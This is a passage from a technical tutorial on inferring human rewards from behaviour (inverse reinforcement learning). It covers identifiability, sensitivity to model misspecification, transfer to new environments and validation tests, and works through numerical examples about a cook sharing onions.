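Even assuming that the cook is rational isn't enough to identify their reward. Any behavior is perfectly rational under a reward of 1 for doing whatever the cook does and 0 for anything else. To exclude this reward, the observer has to make assumptions about rewards as well as planners, for example that rewards are weighted sums of a few features, such as the partner's benefit. This reward is also useless for transfer, since it doesn't specify what to do when the cook's old rule no longer makes sense.

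### Asking the person, or looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions *normative* because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The same argument applies to human observers, yet people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore infer that people must already share some of these assumptions.

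The observer could also ask the cook what they value. Speaking is also an action, so the framework treats it as part of the policy, and an observer who hears "I care about my partner" has to assume that people tend to say what they value. This is usually reasonable, though people's answers can change with the order of the questions. Asking is still worthwhile because it relies on a different assumption from watching. A cook who is clumsy with onions may still state their wishes clearly, and one who flatters their partner in conversation may reveal different values while cooking. Agreement between the two sources supports both, unless the same thing distorts them. For example, a cook might share onions and talk about sharing only to look generous.

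The process that produces a choice is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand. She calls his bet, either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. The Alice who wants money estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she is likely to win. The Alice who wants to flatter Bob estimates them from his confident manner and calls if she is likely to *lose*. Both make the same move, but anyone who could read the two procedures would know which Alice wanted the money. However, it is hard to know what the parts of the procedure stand for, because a brain doesn't have a variable labelled "chance of winning", as a computer program might.

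### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

If the observer knows what the cook wants in some tasks, the observer can use those tasks to infer the planner. Suppose everyone agrees that giving is worth exactly 1 less than keeping in a practice task, and the cook gives 12 per cent of the time. The log-odds of giving are −1.99, so the cook's rationality parameter is about 2. If the cook is equally reliable in the simpler kitchen, sharing 20 onions in 100 implies that sharing is worth 0.69 less than keeping, on the same scale as the practice task.

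Shah and colleagues tried this with planners too complicated to describe with a single parameter. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around grids with rewards on seven squares. Of the first six, one planned perfectly, one gave in to temptation, one avoided temptation, one looked only a short way ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers modeled the planner with a neural network. In one method, they trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. In another, they started with a network already trained to plan well and learned the planner and the rewards together.

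The table shows how much true reward an ideal planner earned by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column instead shows how often the inferred planner and reward correctly predicted the perfect demonstrator's moves after the walls were rearranged.

| How the observer got the planner | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, perfect demonstrator | Moves predicted, perfect demonstrator |
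|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the rewards, from a good planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned with the rewards, from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Used an exact planning formula | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner beat both standard assumptions on average. Assuming optimal choice was particularly risky because it earned only 8.5 per cent when the demonstrator followed Boltzmann choice.

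The method that learned everything from scratch made the best predictions, even with the walls in new places, but the rewards it inferred were worthless. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. A flexible planner can make up for a wrong reward, so accurate prediction doesn't show that the reward is right. Poor prediction doesn't show that the reward is wrong, either. The exact formula predicted only about a quarter of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good, but it recovered the most useful reward.

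When Shah and colleagues replaced the exact formula with a neural network, performance fell by about 11 percentage points for the perfect demonstrator. They judged that such losses outweighed the gain from learning demonstrators' biases. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoided the problem by dropping the planner and training a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. Their method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. But the new behaviour has to come from the same kind of demonstrator as the training examples, so the method still relies on people planning in the same way across tasks.

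It also needs examples of behaviour with known rewards, which are easy to produce in simulation but hard to obtain from people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that an experimenter who claims to know a person's reward must have inferred it, and may have relied on a wrong assumption. Paying people doesn't avoid this problem. Some of the public-goods players gave to computers, and an observer who assumed that money was their whole reward would have learned the wrong planner.

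### How much a wrong model matters

Any model of human choice will be somewhat wrong, so an observer needs to know how much damage a small mistake does. Skalse and Abate write $f$ for the behavioural model that the observer assumes and $g$ for how the demonstrator really chooses. The algorithm then arrives at a reward $\hat R$ that satisfies

$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ tolerates $g$ if every such $\hat R$ agrees with the true reward $R^*$ on what matters, which may be the best policies or the ranking of all policies. The table shows which demonstrators each model tolerates when the observer assumes the correct dynamics and discount factor.

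| Assumed model | Still finds the best policies | Still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | Any demonstrator who takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Boltzmann choice with a different rationality parameter |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy with a different weight on entropy |
| Optimal choice | None | None |

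A wrong rationality parameter is harmless here because it only multiplies the whole reward by a positive number, which doesn't change any rankings. The parameter may depend on the reward, as when people take more care in jobs that matter more to them. But it has to be the same in every state, so a cook who is less reliable when the kitchen is hectic doesn't meet the condition.

Boltzmann inference can fail if the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model instead. Suppose a useful gift earns the cook 2.3 instead of 3, and the rationality parameter and the weight on entropy are both 1. Giving to an empty-handed partner is still the best action, but the cook does it only 46 per cent of the time, because a gift raises the risk of a slip that loses reward at the next onion. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice therefore concludes that keeping is better. A machine that acts on this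 conclusion keeps every onion and earns 20 instead of a possible 21.6.

A model that assumes optimal choice leaves no room for errors, because it treats every action the demonstrator avoids as worse than the ones they take. Under this model, a cook who is indifferent between keeping something and giving it away, but always keeps it out of habit, will seem to dislike giving. Even when the model is correct, the ranking of all policies usually cannot be inferred from the demonstrator's choices.

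### Small errors about patience, chance and behaviour

All three models need the correct discount factor. Suppose the walker in the corridor always advances and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. One reward that then fits the record has a potential of 100 on the middle state. It gives 89 for entering the middle, −11 for staying there and −99 for moving on to the goal. At a discount factor of 0.89, walking to the goal returns 89 − 0.89 × 99 = 0.89, and advancing is the best action at each step. At 0.9, the same walk returns 89 − 0.9 × 99 = −0.1, so a machine that maximizes this reward with the walker's discount factor would never leave the start.

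Errors about the dynamics can do similar damage. Suppose the cook throws onions and the observer believes that half of them land. Under that belief, a reward of 3 for landing and 0 for falling averages 1.5 per throw, and so does a reward of 1,003 for landing and −1,000 for falling. If 51% of throws actually land, the second reward averages about 21.5. Keeping an onion earns 2, so a machine with the second reward would throw every onion it could.

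Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong, however slightly, the observer can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. STARC distance runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two rewards have almost nothing in common. The result covers the three standard models and any other model whose predicted choices don't change under potential shaping (for the discount factor) or S′-redistribution (for the dynamics).

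A slight mismatch in the policy can also reverse the inferred preference. A cook who prefers giving onions away by 0.01 gives away 50.25 per cent of them, and one who prefers keeping them by 0.01 gives away 49.75 per cent, so opposite preferences can produce almost identical policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude from results of this kind that very mild errors in a model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

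These are worst cases, though. An algorithm biased toward numbers close to zero is unlikely to infer a potential of 100 or a reward of −1,000. Skalse and Abate's proof about slightly different policies relies on people who are nearly indifferent to everything, which they consider unlikely. They suggest excluding very small rewards. Doing so adds another assumption about what people value, though a mild one.

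### When the error stays small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a discouraging result and an encouraging one. It considers an observer who picks the reward weights that make the recorded choices most probable, and assumes that the correct model would identify those weights uniquely.

The discouraging result applies when actions lie on a continuous scale. Suppose the cook can pour the partner any amount of soup, and the notebook contains a single entry of 237 millilitres. A cook with an unusual reward might choose as the model predicts, except for a strong pull towards amounts very close to 237. If the range is narrow enough, this cook's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's. Yet the notebook entry is far more probable for this cook than for any other, so an observer who knew about the pull would infer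 the unusual reward. Hong and colleagues prove that such a demonstrator exists for any record and any assumed model, however small the allowed difference in behaviour. The squared error in the inferred weights can exceed half of the largest possible value. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

The encouraging result requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards, by at least some amount $c$, as the reward weights change. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If the condition holds for both the true policy and the model, then

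$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ are the inferred weights, $\theta^*$ the true ones, $\pi^*$ the demonstrator's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy the model predicts for the true weights. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 when the policies agree and grows as the model assigns lower probability to the demonstrator's choices.

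For the cook who tosses a coin for one onion in ten, the model predicts giving 20 per cent of the time, but the actual rate is 23 per cent, so the divergence is 0.0027. For rewards between the true and inferred values, $c$ is 0.16, so the formula limits the error in the reward difference to about 0.18. The true difference is −1.39 and the inferred one is −1.21, so the actual error is also about 0.18. Because the formula limits the *squared* error, halving the limit on the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

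Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor. This result appears to conflict with Skalse and Abate's because the two papers make different assumptions about ambiguity. The number $c$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the fit, so the formula gives no bound on the divergence if potential shaping makes that curvature zero in some direction. The observer has to remove the ambiguity first, perhaps by restricting the features, and then justify the restriction.

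The limit can also be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of up to 3.6. By comparison, someone who always makes the same choice diverges by only 0.69 from a model that gives each action a 50% chance.

### Irrational people can be easier to read

If the observer knows how someone is irrational, the irrationality can reveal more about their values than perfect planning would. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four equally likely rewards that put different weights on speed. A driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four rewards, so the observer gained only 0.004 nats of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who looked only three steps ahead merged normally if speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake if it mattered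 a lot. The observer then gained 0.70 nats, about half of the total.

They found the same effect in small random problems. Of the eight kinds of irrationality they simulated, seven revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did, at some setting. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

These benefits depend on having roughly the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased demonstrators as if they were only noisy, the results were sometimes worse than keeping the initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward without considering a better one further away, and the observer concluded that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength often gave much better results than assuming noise. Even the wrong model of short-sightedness helped when the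 person was short-sighted. An observer with limited time should therefore work out which biases are present before measuring any precisely.

### What human data add

Chan and colleagues used only simulated demonstrators, as did Shah and colleagues. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people landing a simulated spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a landing pad off to one side. An observer who assumed near-perfect piloting misjudged the pad's position, and the error shrank as the assumed model of the pilot moved towards one trained on the players' own flights. This is encouraging evidence that better models of human behaviour give better estimates of rewards. However, the only unknown was the pad's position, which the experimenters had set, and they assumed that every player was trying to land there.

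More recent work uses richer data, but the observer has less to check the inferred reward against. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) analyses treatment records from intensive care. The clinicians may have seen things that were never recorded, in which case a standard algorithm will infer a misleading reward from their choices. The paper's new algorithm estimates how much may be missing. This helps an observer decide how far to trust the inferred reward, but it can't confirm what the clinicians valued.

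Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, hold the reward fixed and infer what a driver fails to notice. From 125 simulated drives by each of 1,000 agents, they recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Their model assumes that drivers attend to whatever matters most for the journey, and for parked cars this effect outweighed the bias they were trying to measure. They also tested the method in real road scenes, but still with artificial drivers.

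Another common assumption is that the way people choose doesn't change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and infers rewards from someone who is still learning the task. This approach should suit data like those from the public-goods games, where confused players contribute less as they learn.

### Is not noticing a mistake?

Robotics researchers have also questioned the assumption that people are equally reliable about everything they value. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own rationality parameter, which represents how much attention the person pays to that feature. If the parameter is close to zero, the demonstrations reveal nothing about the feature's weight, and the robot asks the person for more demonstrations that focus on that feature.

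This makes the model more realistic but limits what can be inferred from the original record. If each parameter multiplies its own weight, choices reveal only the products. In the two kitchens, the observer inferred a weight of 2.77 on the cook's own costs and 1.39 on the partner's benefit. A cook who gives both a weight of 2.77, but attends to the partner half as reliably, would leave the same record, so even the ratio of the weights cannot be determined.

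Part of this question is empirical. The observer could track where the cook looks, or point out the partner's empty hands and see whether the cook gives more. But even if the cook does give more when reminded, it could be that the cook cares about the partner and sometimes forgets, or that forgetting is part of not caring very much. More recordings won't settle this, because it depends on whether a lapse of attention counts as a mistake. That is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers can't avoid.

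Such an assumption is easiest to defend when people with different views accept it and the conclusion doesn't need anything stronger. The observer can conclude that the cook would rather keep an onion than give it away by assuming only that the cook takes the better action more often than not. The observer must also assume that the cook pays equal attention to the partner and to the cook's own costs in order to conclude that the partner matters half as much to the cook as those costs do. Anyone who thinks busy cooks overlook their partners has good reason to accept the first conclusion but reject the second.

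## Using an inferred reward in a new environment

A machine that takes over from the cook may work in a different kitchen, plan further ahead and make fewer slips. *Transfer* means using a reward inferred in one setting to guide an agent in another. The usual measure of its success is regret, or lost true reward. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the inferred reward in the new setting, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_{\pi} J_{\text{new}}(\pi) - J_{\text{new}}(\hat\pi),$$

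where $J_{\text{new}}$ is the expected return under the *true* reward, with the new dynamics and discount factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of environments if the regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every one of them. They include the maximum causal entropy bonus for unpredictability in the return. Because the formula contains the true reward, researchers can compute regret only in simulations where they wrote that reward themselves.

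### How the machine differs from the cook

The new environment may have different dynamics. When the partner moved across the room and half of the throws began to miss, the machine calculated that a throw was worth 1.5 on average, assuming a reward of 0 for a dropped onion. But the record from the original kitchen is consistent with any reward for a dropped onion. If the observer happens to infer a reward of 10, a throw to an empty-handed partner is worth 6.5 on average, and the machine throws every onion it picks up.

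The discount factor may change too, because whoever builds the machine chooses how far ahead it plans.

A difference in ability is often a difference in dynamics. A robot that never misses has the same choice between keeping and throwing as the cook, with better odds. New actions are harder to handle. A reward for "keep" and "give" has no value for slicing the onion first, so somebody has to supply one, much as the cooking-game researchers linked onions to money by hand. The theorems below avoid this problem by assuming that the person and the machine have the same states and actions. Even then, part of the reward may reflect the person's physical limits. If the cook dislikes walking because of sore feet, a machine with the same reward will skip helpful trips that would cause nobody any discomfort.

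Finally, the machine may optimise harder than the demonstrator did. Suppose that in the simpler kitchen giving is worth 0.1 less than keeping, but the observer infers that it is worth 0.1 more. A Boltzmann agent with a rationality parameter of 1 then gives 52.5 per cent of the time instead of 47.5, and loses an average of 0.005 per onion. A machine that always takes the action it infers to be better gives every onion away and loses 0.1 per onion, 20 times as much. A strong optimiser may also enter situations that no demonstrator reached, as the feeding robot did when it carried its spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head.

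### Why even a slight change can be too much

The corridor's shaped reward, with its potential of 10 on the middle, fits a walker with a discount factor of 0.9. A machine given the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 never reaches the goal, because under that reward entering the middle and staying forever is worth 8, while walking on to the goal is worth only 4.5. Its true return is 0 instead of the 0.5 it would get by reaching the goal.

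A smaller change in patience takes a larger potential to strand the machine. With the potential of 10 used here, the machine reaches the goal at any discount factor between 8/9 (about 0.889) and 1. A potential of 12 strands it at 0.89, and a potential of 102 at 0.899. All of these potentials fit the walker's record equally well.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects any behavioural model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, which includes the three standard ones (Theorem 54). If the machine's discount factor differs even slightly from the demonstrator's, the rewards that fit the record can have different optimal policies, unless actions in the environment never affect what happens next. They also prove that the candidate rewards can be the maximum STARC distance of 1 apart, whatever the demonstrator does (Theorem 55).

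Theorems 52 and 53 establish the same two results for a change in dynamics, even if the change affects only one state. They apply to models whose predictions stay the same under S′-redistribution, which again include the standard three. Skalse and Abate explain them using a grid with a slippery floor. A step to the right lands on the square to the right, the square above that one, or the square below it, each with probability 1/3. Steps in the other directions work the same way.

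Suppose one reward gives 1 for landing in the column to the right and −1 for landing in the column to the left. A second gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both average 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left and 0 for a step up or down, so no record from that floor can distinguish them. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the machine goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

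Even if only one step in a hundred slips, a diagonal reward of 199 instead of 2 has the same effect, since 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1.

An algorithm biased toward small numbers would probably not choose such a reward, but the machine's protection would then come from that bias, which the demonstrations do not justify.

### Two good fits and a bad third environment

Watching people under two sets of dynamics removes much of this ambiguity if the pair passes the rank test and the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what can go wrong when the observer has only a finite number of observations.

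Their example has two states, which I call good and bad in the table below, and two actions, A and B. The true reward is 1 for each step in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The discount factor is 0.9, and the experts follow maximum causal entropy policies with an entropy weight of 1.

| Environment | Chance that the next state is bad |
|---|---|
| First | 75%, whatever the agent does |
| Second | 25%, plus a small extra chance $\beta$ after action A in the bad state |
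| Third | 100% after action A in the bad state, otherwise 0% |

Experts act in the first two environments. Suppose the observer infers the exact negative of the true reward, so that the good state gives a reward of $-1$ per step. In the first environment the actions make no difference, so the expert chooses at random under either reward, and the wrong reward fits the choices as well as the true one. In the second environment, only one action in one state makes a difference, and the difference is small. With $\beta = 0.01$, an expert in the bad state chooses A 49.8 per cent of the time under the true reward and 50.2 per cent under its negative. The observer would need roughly 50,000 choices in that state to tell the two rewards apart with any confidence. Yet the pair of environments passes the rank test for any $\beta$ above zero.

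In the third environment, the good state is permanent once the agent reaches it. A machine with the negative reward therefore clings to the bad state, choosing A about 96 per cent of the time. Its regret is about 4.81, averaged over the two starting states, out of a possible return of about 16.2. (The paper prints a different rule for the third environment, which would give a regret of about 1.14. The published 4.81 matches the rule in the table.)

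### The angle between two environments

The rank test gives only a pass or a fail, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a measure of how different two environments are. For each environment, they take all the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same. In the two-state example, these changes form a straight line once added constants are set aside. In the first environment, the line runs from the true reward to its negative. With $\beta = 0.01$, the second environment's line is only about 0.4 degrees away, so an error along the first line is almost undetectable from behaviour in both environments. The third environment's line is about 49 degrees from the first, which is why the same error does so much damage there.

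With more states, the lines become higher-dimensional spaces, and *principal angles*, ordered from smallest to largest, describe how these spaces are tilted relative to each other. The first principal angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in any environment. The second is above zero exactly when the environments pass the rank test.

The first guarantee applies to a reward inferred from two experts. Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the most that either expert's policy falls short of the best policy for the inferred reward, and let $\theta_2$ be the second principal angle. In any new dynamics, the regret is at most

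$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. In the two-state example, the angle alone multiplies $\hat\varepsilon$ by about 98,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01, but only by about 11 when $\beta$ is 0.75, the largest value possible.

The constants make the limit far looser. Two of their factors grow exponentially with how far ahead the agents plan, and one of these also grows as the experts become more reliable. For the two-state example, with rewards no larger than 1, the product of these two factors is about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that they describe a worst case. The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting regret.

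The second guarantee needs only one expert but covers only environments similar to the expert's. The regret is at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\},$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards the observer considers possible. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. A slight change in the dynamics always produces a small angle. A large change sometimes does too: if the chance of the bad state in the first environment fell from 75 to 25 per cent whatever the agent did, the angle would be zero, because the actions still wouldn't matter.

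Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also tested the idea on a grid where wind pushed one simulated expert north and another east. Stronger wind widened the angle between the two environments, and the inferred rewards then worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rearranged controls.

### Why the two sets of theorems don't conflict

Skalse and Abate show that no guarantee is possible for an inferred reward once the dynamics change, even slightly, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour provide one for slight changes. Both results are correct. They differ because they rest on different assumptions about which rewards are possible and use different measures of error.

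| | Skalse and Abate | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reward depend on the next state? | Yes | No |
| Is there a limit on the size of rewards? | No | Yes |
| Measure of error | STARC distance, which ignores overall size | True reward lost |

If the reward can't depend on the next state, it can't be shifted between the possible outcomes of an action, and Skalse and Abate note that Theorems 52 and 53 then no longer apply. Potential shaping is still possible, however, and with unbounded potentials it can turn a slight change in dynamics into a large loss. The second guarantee prevents this by limiting the size of rewards, which keeps $D$ finite.

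The size of the error also depends on how it is measured. On the floor that slips once in a hundred steps, dividing every reward by 199 brings them all within a limit of 1. The two rewards still lead to opposite directions on a dry floor, so their STARC distance doesn't change. But a machine that goes the wrong way now loses only about 0.01 per step, because the demonstrator hardly cared about the direction.

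For slight changes, then, the limit on size matters most. Excluding the next state from the reward becomes more important when the new environment is very different. If every onion arrives safely in two kitchens, we can't infer the reward for a dropped onion from the records, however wide the angle between the kitchens. A guarantee for *all* new dynamics therefore has to assume that the reward for a throw is the same whether or not the onion lands.

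That assumption would be a serious mistake in the cook example. An algorithm that learned in the original kitchen that giving earns a reward of 3 would still credit the machine with 3 for every throw to an empty-handed partner, including the half that end on the floor. The machine would keep throwing, as the cloned policy wrongly did. The observer could instead add "onion on the floor" as a state with a separate reward, but would then have to watch the cook somewhere that onions sometimes fall.

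Neither of the two guarantees covers a new discount factor. Limiting the size of the rewards helps here too, at least in the corridor. If every reward must be between -20 and 20, the potential on the middle can't exceed 21, and a machine with a discount factor between 0.895 and 0.9 still walks to the goal when only the middle has a potential.

### Choosing where to watch

If some pairs of environments reveal much more than others, an observer who can choose should choose well. The method of Villin and colleagues does this in two phases. During a warm-up, the algorithm asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn. It then fits the reward and scores each environment $P$ by its *information gain*,

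$$g(P) = \max_{v} \frac{v^\top H_P\, v}{v^\top H\, v},$$

where $v$ is a combination of reward weights that at least one available environment can reveal, $H_P$ is the curvature of the fit for one more demonstration in $P$, and $H$ is the total curvature so far. The score is high if $P$ would reveal a lot about some combination that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The algorithm requests the next demonstration in the environment with the highest score, refits the reward and repeats.

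Suppose the observer can use ten kitchens, nine with the same costs as kitchen A and one with the costs of kitchen B. If each demonstration is a single choice, a kitchen's score is one divided by the number of demonstrations so far in kitchens with the same costs. The algorithm therefore splits its demonstrations evenly between the two sets of costs, while an observer who cycles through the kitchens gets the same equation from nine tenths of the demonstrations.

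Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the worst regret across the available environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For cycling, they prove only an upper bound that grows with the number of environments.

In an environment outside the available set, the limit on regret has a second term that more demonstrations can't reduce. This term covers combinations of weights that matter in the new environment but can't be inferred from any of the available environments. For example, if the partner says thank you for every onion in all ten kitchens, demonstrations in those kitchens can't show how much the person values the thanks and how much they value the partner's benefit. The machine may then act wrongly with a partner who stays silent.

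Villin and colleagues tested the methods on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then measured its worst regret across 1,000 new ones. In one kind of set, the environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while the other kind contained some near-duplicates and some unusual environments.

| Method | Worst regret, evenly varied set | Worst regret, unevenly varied set |
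|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling through the environments | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in a single environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behaviour cloning in a single environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Active choice helps mainly when the environments vary unevenly. It worked slightly better without the warm-up, although the proof requires it. In practice, nobody can compute how long the warm-up must be, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations.

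The last two rows show that when both methods saw only one environment, the copied policy did better than the inferred reward in the worst new environment. In these tests, IRL outperformed cloning only when it could learn from several environments.

The simulated expert followed the assumed behavioural model exactly, and the algorithm was given the expert's rationality parameter and the relevant features. If the expert falls short of the model, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the shortfall. The method is better suited to tasks whose environment is easy to change. Villin and colleagues suggest changing the friction of objects in a robotics lab or the road conditions in a driving simulator, which is easy compared with getting a skilled operator's time. Rearranging a working kitchen a hundred times would be much harder, and the cook's reward would have to stay the same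 throughout.

### Solving both environments together

Often the observer can't choose the environments but has a record of an expert acting in the old one and ordinary data about how the new one behaves. The obvious approach is to infer the reward first and then plan with it. Hao and colleagues (May 2026) point out that the inference step never satisfies the equations for the old environment perfectly, and the planning step then uses the remaining error as part of the reward.

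Their *coupled minimax* method solves the equations for both environments together. The algorithm uses one set of functions to represent the values in the two environments and another to detect where those values violate the equations, then adjusts the first set to make the violations small. It can still adjust the old environment's solution while solving the new one, which cancels the part of the error directly proportional to the error left over from the first stage. Errors in the estimated dynamics remain. The new environment can have different dynamics, discount factor and temperature.

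Hao and colleagues tested it on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 possible treatments. They had 2,500 simulated expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one.

| Temperature in the new environment | Regret, two stages | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

At the lowest temperature, the coupled method reduced the squared error in estimated treatment values from 5.4 to 3.2, but regret fell by only about 2 per cent because better estimates rarely changed which treatment looked best. Regret was about three times as high at the lowest temperature as at the highest, regardless of method. The theoretical limit on regret also grows as the temperature falls, which is consistent with the danger of optimising an imperfect reward too hard.

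The method doesn't identify which of the rewards that fit the record is right. Hao and colleagues choose one in advance by fixing the average reward in each state, and they say that they study what happens after that choice. The choice is harmless while the machine stays in the old environment, but it can determine what the machine does in a new one.

For example, an observer of the original kitchen might assume that the rewards for keeping and giving average zero in each state. With a discount factor of 0.9, only the following reward satisfies this assumption and is equivalent to the cook's true one.

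| Partner's onion now | Keep | Give |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | −0.175 |
| Has one | 1.675 | −1.675 |

In the original kitchen, a machine with this reward alternates between giving and keeping, as the cook does at their best. In the simpler kitchen, where the partner uses up every gift before the next onion arrives, the machine keeps every onion because its inferred reward is 0.175 for keeping and −0.175 for giving. Under the true reward, giving earns 3 and keeping earns 2, so the machine loses 1 on every onion. If the observer had instead assumed that keeping earns 2 in both states, they would have inferred the true reward, but they can't use better statistics to choose between the assumptions.

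### Rewards that depend only on the state

A popular remedy is to let the reward depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward has this form and the environment meets their condition on how states connect, the inferred reward leads to the right behaviour under all dynamics. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) argues more intuitively that preferences about states alone should depend less on the dynamics the expert faced. Its algorithm can also learn such a reward from a record of the states visited, without the actions. This is useful when the machine's actions differ from the person's, since "the partner has an onion" means the same thing however the partner got it.

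The remedy fails if the person cares about transitions between states. In the corridor, the true reward gives 1 for arriving at the goal, while the state-only reward that fits the walker's behaviour gives 1/9 for every step spent there. Suppose the goal is a counter where the walker delivers parcels, and in a new building the walker can go back and fetch another. Starting from the middle, going back and forth earns a true reward of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + ⋯, or about 5.3. A machine with the state-only reward delivers one parcel and then stays at the counter, earning a true reward of 1.

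Restricting the reward to depend only on the state also doesn't solve the problem of limited data. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example, the true reward and its negative both depend only on the state, so the restriction would not have excluded the negative.

An observer can make the restriction more realistic by adding information to the state, such as whether the walker has just delivered a parcel. But each addition creates new rewards to infer, and the demonstrations have to include situations that distinguish them. If the walker makes one delivery and stops, the observer can't tell whether a second would be worth the trip.

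## Testing an inferred reward before an agent uses it

An algorithm that infers a reward from one observed delivery will still assign some value to a second, and an agent using that reward will act on that value. Before it does, someone has to look for evidence that the inferred reward is wrong. The tests below can provide such evidence, but they can't prove that a reward is right. They are listed roughly in order of the resources they require, starting with the least.

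| Test | Grounds for rejection | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recover known rewards from simulated people | The method returns the wrong weights | Whether real people resemble the simulated ones |
| Predict choices kept out of the fitting | Predictions no better than overall frequencies | Other rewards that predict the same choices |
| Predict choices in a new environment | Choices fall outside the predicted range | Causes that the new environment didn't change |
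| Intervene where explanations disagree | A rival explanation predicts better | Explanations nobody listed |
| Collect fresh choices or judgements in the target task | People choose or approve something else | Rare situations, and errors of judgement |
| Inspect what the reward responds to | An irrelevant feature can change the best behaviour | How an agent will behave overall |
| Let an agent optimise the reward in simulation | The agent scores well by doing things people reject | Whatever the simulator leaves out |

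### Recovering known rewards

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends a check called *parameter recovery*, which needs no human participants. The observer simulates the choices of a demonstrator with known weights, fits the model to those choices and compares the fitted weights with the known ones.

Suppose the invented cook puts a weight of 1.39 on the partner's benefit and 2.77 on their own costs, and makes 100 choices in each of kitchens A and B. Over many repetitions, the estimates of the weight on the partner's benefit centre on roughly the right value, and about 95 per cent of them fall between 0.5 and 2.3. That is precise enough to show that the cook cares about the partner, but not how much.

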